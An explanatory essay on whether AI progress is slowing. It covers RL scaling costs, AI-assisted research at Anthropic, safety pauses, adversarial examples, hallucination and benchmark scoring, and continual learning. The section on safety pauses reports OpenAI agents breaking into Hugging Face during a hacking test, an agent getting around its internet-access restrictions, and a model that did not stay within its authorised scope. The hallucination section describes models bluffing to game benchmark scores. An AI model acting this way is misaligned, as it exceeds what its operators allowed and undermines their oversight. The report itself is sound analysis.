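Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays (2026). His main argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), is that developers could scale up reinforcement learning cheaply only while it was a small part of the cost of training. Suppose a company spends $100 million on pre-training and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total from $101 million to $110 million. Once each costs $100 million, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from $200 million to $1.1 billion. Ord estimated that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

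Longer reasoning has a similar drawback. For example, o3's best score on ARC-AGI was expensive. A company pays for pre-training once but for inference compute every time somebody asks a question.

Ord's argument about the budget is sound, and it leads to a testable prediction. The prediction would fail if algorithms improved fast enough to offset the slower growth in computing power, or if somebody found another neglected stage of training to scale up.

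Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy (September 2026). His claim is about the limit of a method, so it could be true even if Epoch's index kept rising by 15 points a year. Technology writer Ramez Naam asks in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) why AI's help with AI research has not produced a visible surge. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The steady slope of Epoch's index since 2024 gives some support to his view that there has been no surge.

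### AI systems as research assistants

Developers do not expect a slowdown. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that if the trend in time horizons continues, in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

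Anthropic's forecast for 2027 is compatible with even a marked slowdown from the recent pace. From 16 hours in March 2026, a doubling every four months, the recent rate, would give 128 hours a year later, or about three working weeks. A doubling every seven months, the rate since 2019, would reach the same point at the end of 2027.

AI systems now do part of the research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably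 mattered more in late 2025.

This would be the strongest evidence so far against a slowdown, but it is fragile. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that the released models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. This may explain why Naam, writing before METR's assessment, saw so little acceleration.

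Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this as a way to avoid helping rivals go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly, though its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

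Staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Bottlenecks could explain the gap between 12 and 2. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, making the other half 12 times as fast shortens the project to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54 per cent of its original length, a speed-up of 1.8. Even infinitely fast assistants could only double the pace. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used a model with bottlenecks of this kind to estimate how far extra code speeds up Anthropic's research, though he warns that some of his colleagues disagree with it. People may also overestimate how much the tools help them.

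A faster pace does not necessarily mean higher research productivity, because the computing power that AI assistants use is a research expense. If Anthropic doubled its pace by more than doubling its research spending, each dollar bought less than before. METR saw figures for the company's spending on AI agents, but the public version leaves out the details needed to tell whether productivity rose.

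METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would rule out further acceleration. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September 2026, but people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agent completed successfully, as Help Net Security reported that month.

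### Pauses for safety

In the second half of 2026, developers also began to hold back systems that had become very capable in unwanted ways. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

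On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A newer model, GPT-6.2, was on ARC Prize's results page by November, so the interruption to published scores was short.

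Such pauses can look like diminishing returns. If a company normally gains 15 points a year on Epoch's index and stops training for two months, it gains 12.5 that year, a sixth less, even though its methods work as well as ever. Withholding a finished model has the same effect on public scores without slowing the research. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much internal and released models can differ.

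A slowdown caused by scaling limits should show up as smaller gains for each unit of computing power used, and it should also affect companies that did not pause. A safety pause should not change those gains, and performance should jump when training resumes or the company releases what it held back. Outsiders would need internal scores and training records to tell the two apart, and the companies publish neither in full.

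## Weaknesses that remain after years of work

Image classifiers still misclassify photographs altered too slightly for people to notice. Language models still produce false statements that sound confident, and they stop learning when their training ends. Researchers described these weaknesses years ago and have reduced but not eliminated them. Machine learning grew anyway, because people found uses where the weaknesses did little harm, or ways to work around them.

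### Slightly altered images

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it in ways people could not see. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and frogs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change every number by up to 8, or about 3 per cent of the range.

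Changes this small can have a large effect if they all push the same way. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. Random changes of the maximum size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.035. If the attacker instead raises every number with a positive weight and lowers the rest by the same amount, the total moves by 1.9, 55 times as far.

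A real network is more complicated than a single sum, but an attacker can use backpropagation to calculate how the error depends on each pixel. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, cuts back any change larger than 8, and repeats. The main defence, adversarial training, alters the training photographs in the same way and teaches the network to label them correctly. Each training step then takes roughly nine times as much computation.

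The RobustBench leaderboard compares defended networks using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An ordinary network on it gets 94.8 per cent of unaltered photographs right and 0.0 per cent of altered ones. The best new defence of each year did much better:

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
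| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 91.6% | 65.8% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Accuracy under attack rose by 22 points in the first two years and by 9 in the next four. The later gains also took far more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so the 2023 group added 50 million artificial ones.

The last figure may be too high. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model, which scored 73.7 per cent, as first on the leaderboard. A likely reason is that RobustBench ranks each model by the strongest known attack against it, which can be stronger than AutoAttack. One model from 2021, left out of the table, scored 71.3 per cent under AutoAttack but 64.2 per cent under a stronger attack.

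### A predicted plateau at 90 per cent

The model that scored 73.7 per cent came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which studied how far this approach could go. The study fitted a scaling law like Hoffmann and colleagues' to hundreds of training runs. The law predicted that accuracy under attack would rise slowly and level off near 90 per cent. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. The study's own best model had taken more than 10²¹ operations.

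To find out why the curve levelled off below 100 per cent, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered photographs that had fooled their best model, and they often got these wrong too. Assuming they would have recognised all the others, their average score on the full set of 10,000 would have been 90.5 per cent, almost exactly the level at which the curve flattened. In some cases the attack had turned the picture into a plausible image of something else, so the original label no longer fitted.

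Part of the predicted limit is therefore a fault in the test, as with SWE-bench Verified. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the photographs invalid. Without those, the model scores 79.5 per cent and people score 96.5 per cent, still a gap of 17 points. The human score comes from a very small sample, three people from one team, and the attacks targeted the model's weaknesses rather than human ones.

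### What researchers think of their progress

Many published defences against adversarial examples did not work. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) reports that he and three colleagues spent two months breaking thirteen of them. Two years earlier, he and two others had found that most of the defences presented at one leading conference had not made networks more robust. The inventors had usually tested their defences against attacks that were too weak.

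In his slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) compares this record with that of image generation. Between 2014 and 2022, generated images went from crude pictures to a convincing corgi on a bicycle in Times Square, while pictures of adversarial examples hardly changed over roughly the same period. He also compares adversarial machine learning with cryptography, where designers had a nearly perfect cipher within six years, while defences for neural networks were still being "broken by undergrads".

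He thought there had been some progress. Researchers had learned how to test defences properly, and he was surprised by how well one method now worked on large photographs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a kind of image generator), and takes a vote among the resulting labels. A small change to the original image can shift the vote only slightly, so the method has a mathematical guarantee. Progress elsewhere in machine learning had helped with problems that robustness specialists had struggled to solve. The diffusion model had not been built for defence, and image generators also supplied the artificial photographs behind the CIFAR-10 records.

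*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and harsher. It calls robustness to small image changes a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved", and says that researchers still do not fully understand why the weakness exists. Carlini is one of its four authors, so it is not an independent second opinion.

### Where the attention went

Many papers about adversarial examples are still appearing. Carlini kept a list of them until September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The university's continuation of the list had added another 2,806 by the beginning of September 2026, or about 240 a month. A program chooses the new papers by their resemblance to those on Carlini's list, and they cover many kinds of system besides image classifiers.

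Work on the original problem seems to have slowed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard in July 2026, none newer than 2024. Rando and colleagues say the subfield has turned to language models, where related weaknesses persist. As the strong form of the claim predicts, researchers moved away from a problem they had failed to solve, but only about ten years after it became known. By then, they had newer and far more widely used systems to attack.

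The weakness did not hold back image recognition in general. Szegedy's result came a year after AlexNet, and accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs had reached 99.5 per cent by 2020. Most users had little reason to give up accuracy for protection. Bunzel calculates that defended networks score about 8 percentage points lower on these photographs than ordinary networks of the same design. Somebody sorting holiday photographs faces no attacker and would rather have the extra accuracy. Only users with real opponents, such as a company that filters banned images, need a solution, and they can add other checks or have a person look at doubtful cases.

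### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model's confident falsehoods are usually called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The explanation starts with rare facts. Suppose a collection of text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing gives about a 20 per cent chance that the next mention will concern somebody new. A model that imitates the collection will therefore give birthdays for unfamiliar people about 20 per cent of the time. Since birthdays follow no pattern, it will get only about one in 365 of those right, so just under 20 per cent of all the birthdays it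 gives will be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result about using a model to sort statements into true and false, with equal numbers of each. Ignoring small corrections, the share of falsehoods in the model's own output is at least twice its error rate at this sorting. For unfamiliar birthdays, the model sorts no better than chance, so its error rate is a half and nearly every birthday it produces will be false. Spelling mistakes are rare because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn.

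The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors. Real text contains errors that a model can copy, so actual error rates may be higher.

The result on hallucination applies to models fresh from pre-training, not to every system. These models are trained to imitate text, including its confident tone about obscure people. Later training can teach them not to answer when they are unsure. A program that looks up answers in a reliable database, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates.

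An earlier version of the theory also defined truth in a peculiar way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in that version was any statement the source of the training text might contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacked. The 2025 paper instead separates valid statements from errors, which is closer to what people mean by a hallucination.

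### Tests that reward guessing

Later training has not removed the problem, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers score tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model is right with probability p, guessing earns p points on average, which is never less than the zero it would get for saying "I don't know".

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 answers, and on the other 40 a guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right. The cautious model admits that it does not know those 40, while the bluffing model guesses:

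| Marking | Cautious model | Bluffing model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers lose 3 points | 60 | −20 |

Without a penalty, the bluffing model comes out ahead by making 30 false statements. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The average score from answering is then

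p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which does not fit its own formula.) A model that is 80 per cent sure should still answer, since it gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. A model that is 25 per cent sure would lose 2 points per question.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit.

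OpenAI published figures in September 2025 that illustrate the effect. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, its older model o4-mini answered 24 per cent of questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined the other 52 per cent. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini above the GPT-5 model, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The test is deliberately difficult, so these error rates are much higher than a user would see with everyday questions.

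The comparison supports the idea that models can learn to hold back answers, but gives less support to the idea that public benchmarks are the main obstacle. A company can penalise mistakes in its own training however public leaderboards score them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and it is convenient for a developer to blame tests that the whole field uses. Better scoring also helps only if a model can judge its own confidence. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 did this well after pre-training and less well after reinforcement learning, so some of the necessary information was present before the later training obscured it.

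Researchers kept working on the false statements that language models make. Kalai and colleagues cite surveys of many methods that reduce such statements and several benchmarks that measure them, though few developers gave the benchmarks much attention. Language models spread despite the problem. Developers gave them search engines and programming tools to compensate. People also use the models for work that is easier to check than to do, such as finding a bug or suggesting a better sentence.

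### Why networks forget

A neural network that trains only on new material tends to forget what it learned earlier, which makes it hard to keep a language model current by training it on each day's events. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add 1 to other numbers. When they taught it to add 2, it forgot how to add 1. This effect is now called catastrophic forgetting.

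A neural network can forget old lessons when it learns new ones because both share the same weights. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs by weights of 1 and adds the results, so it correctly gives 2 for the inputs (1,1). It must now learn to give 3 for (1,0). Because the second input is 0, backpropagation changes only the first weight, raising it to 3. The unit now gets the new case right but gives 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer in both cases, and training would find them if it kept alternating between the two.

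The network in this example therefore has enough room for both the old and new material, and backpropagation can train it on both as long as the old examples are still available. Mixing old examples with new ones, called replay, works well. Developers do much the same when they train a new model on both old and recent text, but doing this after every conversation would be too slow and expensive.

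Another approach is to protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing those weights. If the penalty in the example counts as much as the new error, the first weight settles at 2, halfway between its old value and the value that fits the new lesson. Both answers are then wrong by 1. With this method, one network learned several Atari games in sequence, though not as well as separate networks trained on one game each.

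In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in Nature that ordinary networks also gradually lose their ability to learn anything new. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent on an early one to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden units. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented the decline.

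### Notes are not the same as learning

When a chatbot remembers a user's name from last week, the software has usually saved a note and added it to the context window, the text the model processes while answering. This works well for facts and instructions, and it avoids catastrophic forgetting because the model's weights don't change.

But notes take up space, and the model has to process them again each time. Suppose an assistant has a window of a million tokens and its work produces 50,000 tokens an hour. The window fills after 20 hours, which is less than three working days. The software must then discard or summarise something, and may lose a detail that turns out to matter.

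Some skills are also hard to write down. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt and then leaves written advice for the next. In his example, no amount of advice would let a beginner play well on the first try. He considered this the main reason language models were less useful to him than a human employee, who improves over months of corrections.

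Notes can still be more useful than this comparison suggests. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games without any change to its weights, as long as the software saved what the model had already worked out. But those games take far less time to learn than a job.

### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have recently tried to make language models learn by updating their weights without losing what they already know. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (June 2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model rewrite a passage as study notes and then train on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. When the model later answered questions without seeing the passage, it got 47.0 per cent right, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it answered questions about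 the earlier ones less accurately.

A group that included researchers at Meta had more success with forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (October 2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large set of memory slots. When it learned new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. They then tested what it had known before:

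| Training method | Fall in score on older knowledge |
|---|---|
| Changing all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights | 71% |
| Changing selected memory slots | 11% |

The model learned about as many new facts with the third method as with the others.

In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues proposed another method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The teacher is one copy of a model that has been given a worked demonstration. A second copy learns to give similar answers without the demonstration. What it is taught stays close to what it would have written anyway, so the training disturbs its other abilities less. The researchers report that a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

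These are real improvements, but learning a few skills or a set of facts is much less than learning on the job for six months. An 11 per cent loss would also be serious if it happened with every new batch of facts, because ten such losses would leave 0.89¹⁰, or 31 per cent, of the original score. Only longer experiments can show whether losses compound like this.

Research on the problem does not appear to have slowed, and the wider field did not slow either. METR's time horizons grew from minutes to at least 16 hours, even though the models' weights stayed fixed during the tasks. Developers mostly avoided the problem by releasing a new model every few months and giving each one better tools for keeping notes.

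### A score of zero for memory

One widely discussed attempt to measure what is missing gives long-term memory the worst possible mark. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus and Yoshua Bengio are among the many co-authors. They took ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of 10 points, for a total of 100:

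| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| All ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled, but the two memory scores did not change. Both models lost retrieval points for making things up, so the table covers false statements as well as learning after training. Hendrycks and colleagues call large context windows and search tools "capability contortions" that disguise these gaps.

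That is the most debatable part of the method. Keeping a diary improves a person's memory for practical purposes, and an employer would care whether an assistant remembered an instruction, not where it was stored. The zero is good evidence that the models did not form lasting memories the way people do, but weaker evidence about what a product with a good note system can do.

The weights are arbitrary too. Giving every ability 10 points treats hearing as being as important as reasoning. Adding the points also lets strength in some abilities make up for the absence of another, so a model that could never learn anything new might still score 90. Multiplying the scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero. The choice between adding and multiplying depends on whether memory is one useful ability among ten or one that the others require, and we can't tell which from the test.

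The theory behind the categories also comes from studies of how abilities vary among people. Somebody who is good at one verbal test tends to be good at others, so psychologists group these tests together. Machines need not follow this pattern. A model can do research-level mathematics and still forget a new colleague's name by the next day, which would be a strange combination in a person.

### Do these obstacles matter most?

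The argument that these weaknesses hold machine learning back is mainly about reliability. In a 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever said that if language models turned out to have little economic value, the most likely reason would be that people still had to double-check everything. If a model gets 1 per cent of factual claims wrong, about 39 per cent of its reports with 50 claims will contain at least one error, and readers can identify those reports only by checking every claim. In 1960, Bar-Hillel similarly warned that machine translation would still need a person because of the last few errors.

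An employee can usually learn not to repeat a mistake, but when a model with fixed weights makes one, somebody has to write another instruction and check that the model follows it. Deliberate attacks make matters worse because the errors no longer occur at random. A classifier that is wrong about one photograph in a thousand can be wrong every time for an attacker who knows how to alter the photographs.

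Common sense and grammar once seemed to be lasting weaknesses too, but later models mastered them. Any list of remaining obstacles leaves out the ones researchers have already overcome, so it will always make the field look stuck. A system that is cheap and fast enough can also make up for a weakness by brute force, for example by checking every claim in a report against several sources, without having to work the way a person would.

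The age of these obstacles is weaker evidence than it seems that they will persist. Researchers took about 25 years to get past the single-layer perceptron, and almost as long to get from the diagnosis of vanishing gradients to very deep networks. Adversarial examples have been known for 13 years, which is not unusually long by comparison. Catastrophic forgetting has lasted 37 years, but until recently few people had a model worth teaching for months at a time.

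The reply is strongest for false statements, where changes in training have already cut error rates and search tools offer a further check. It is weakest for adversarial examples, because specialists worked on a precisely defined version of the problem for a decade and their best score is still far below that of people. But adversarial examples matter mainly to people who face an attacker. Difficulty with learning after training looks like the most important of these obstacles to AI doing most human jobs, since hardly any job consists entirely of tasks that a newcomer could do from written notes.
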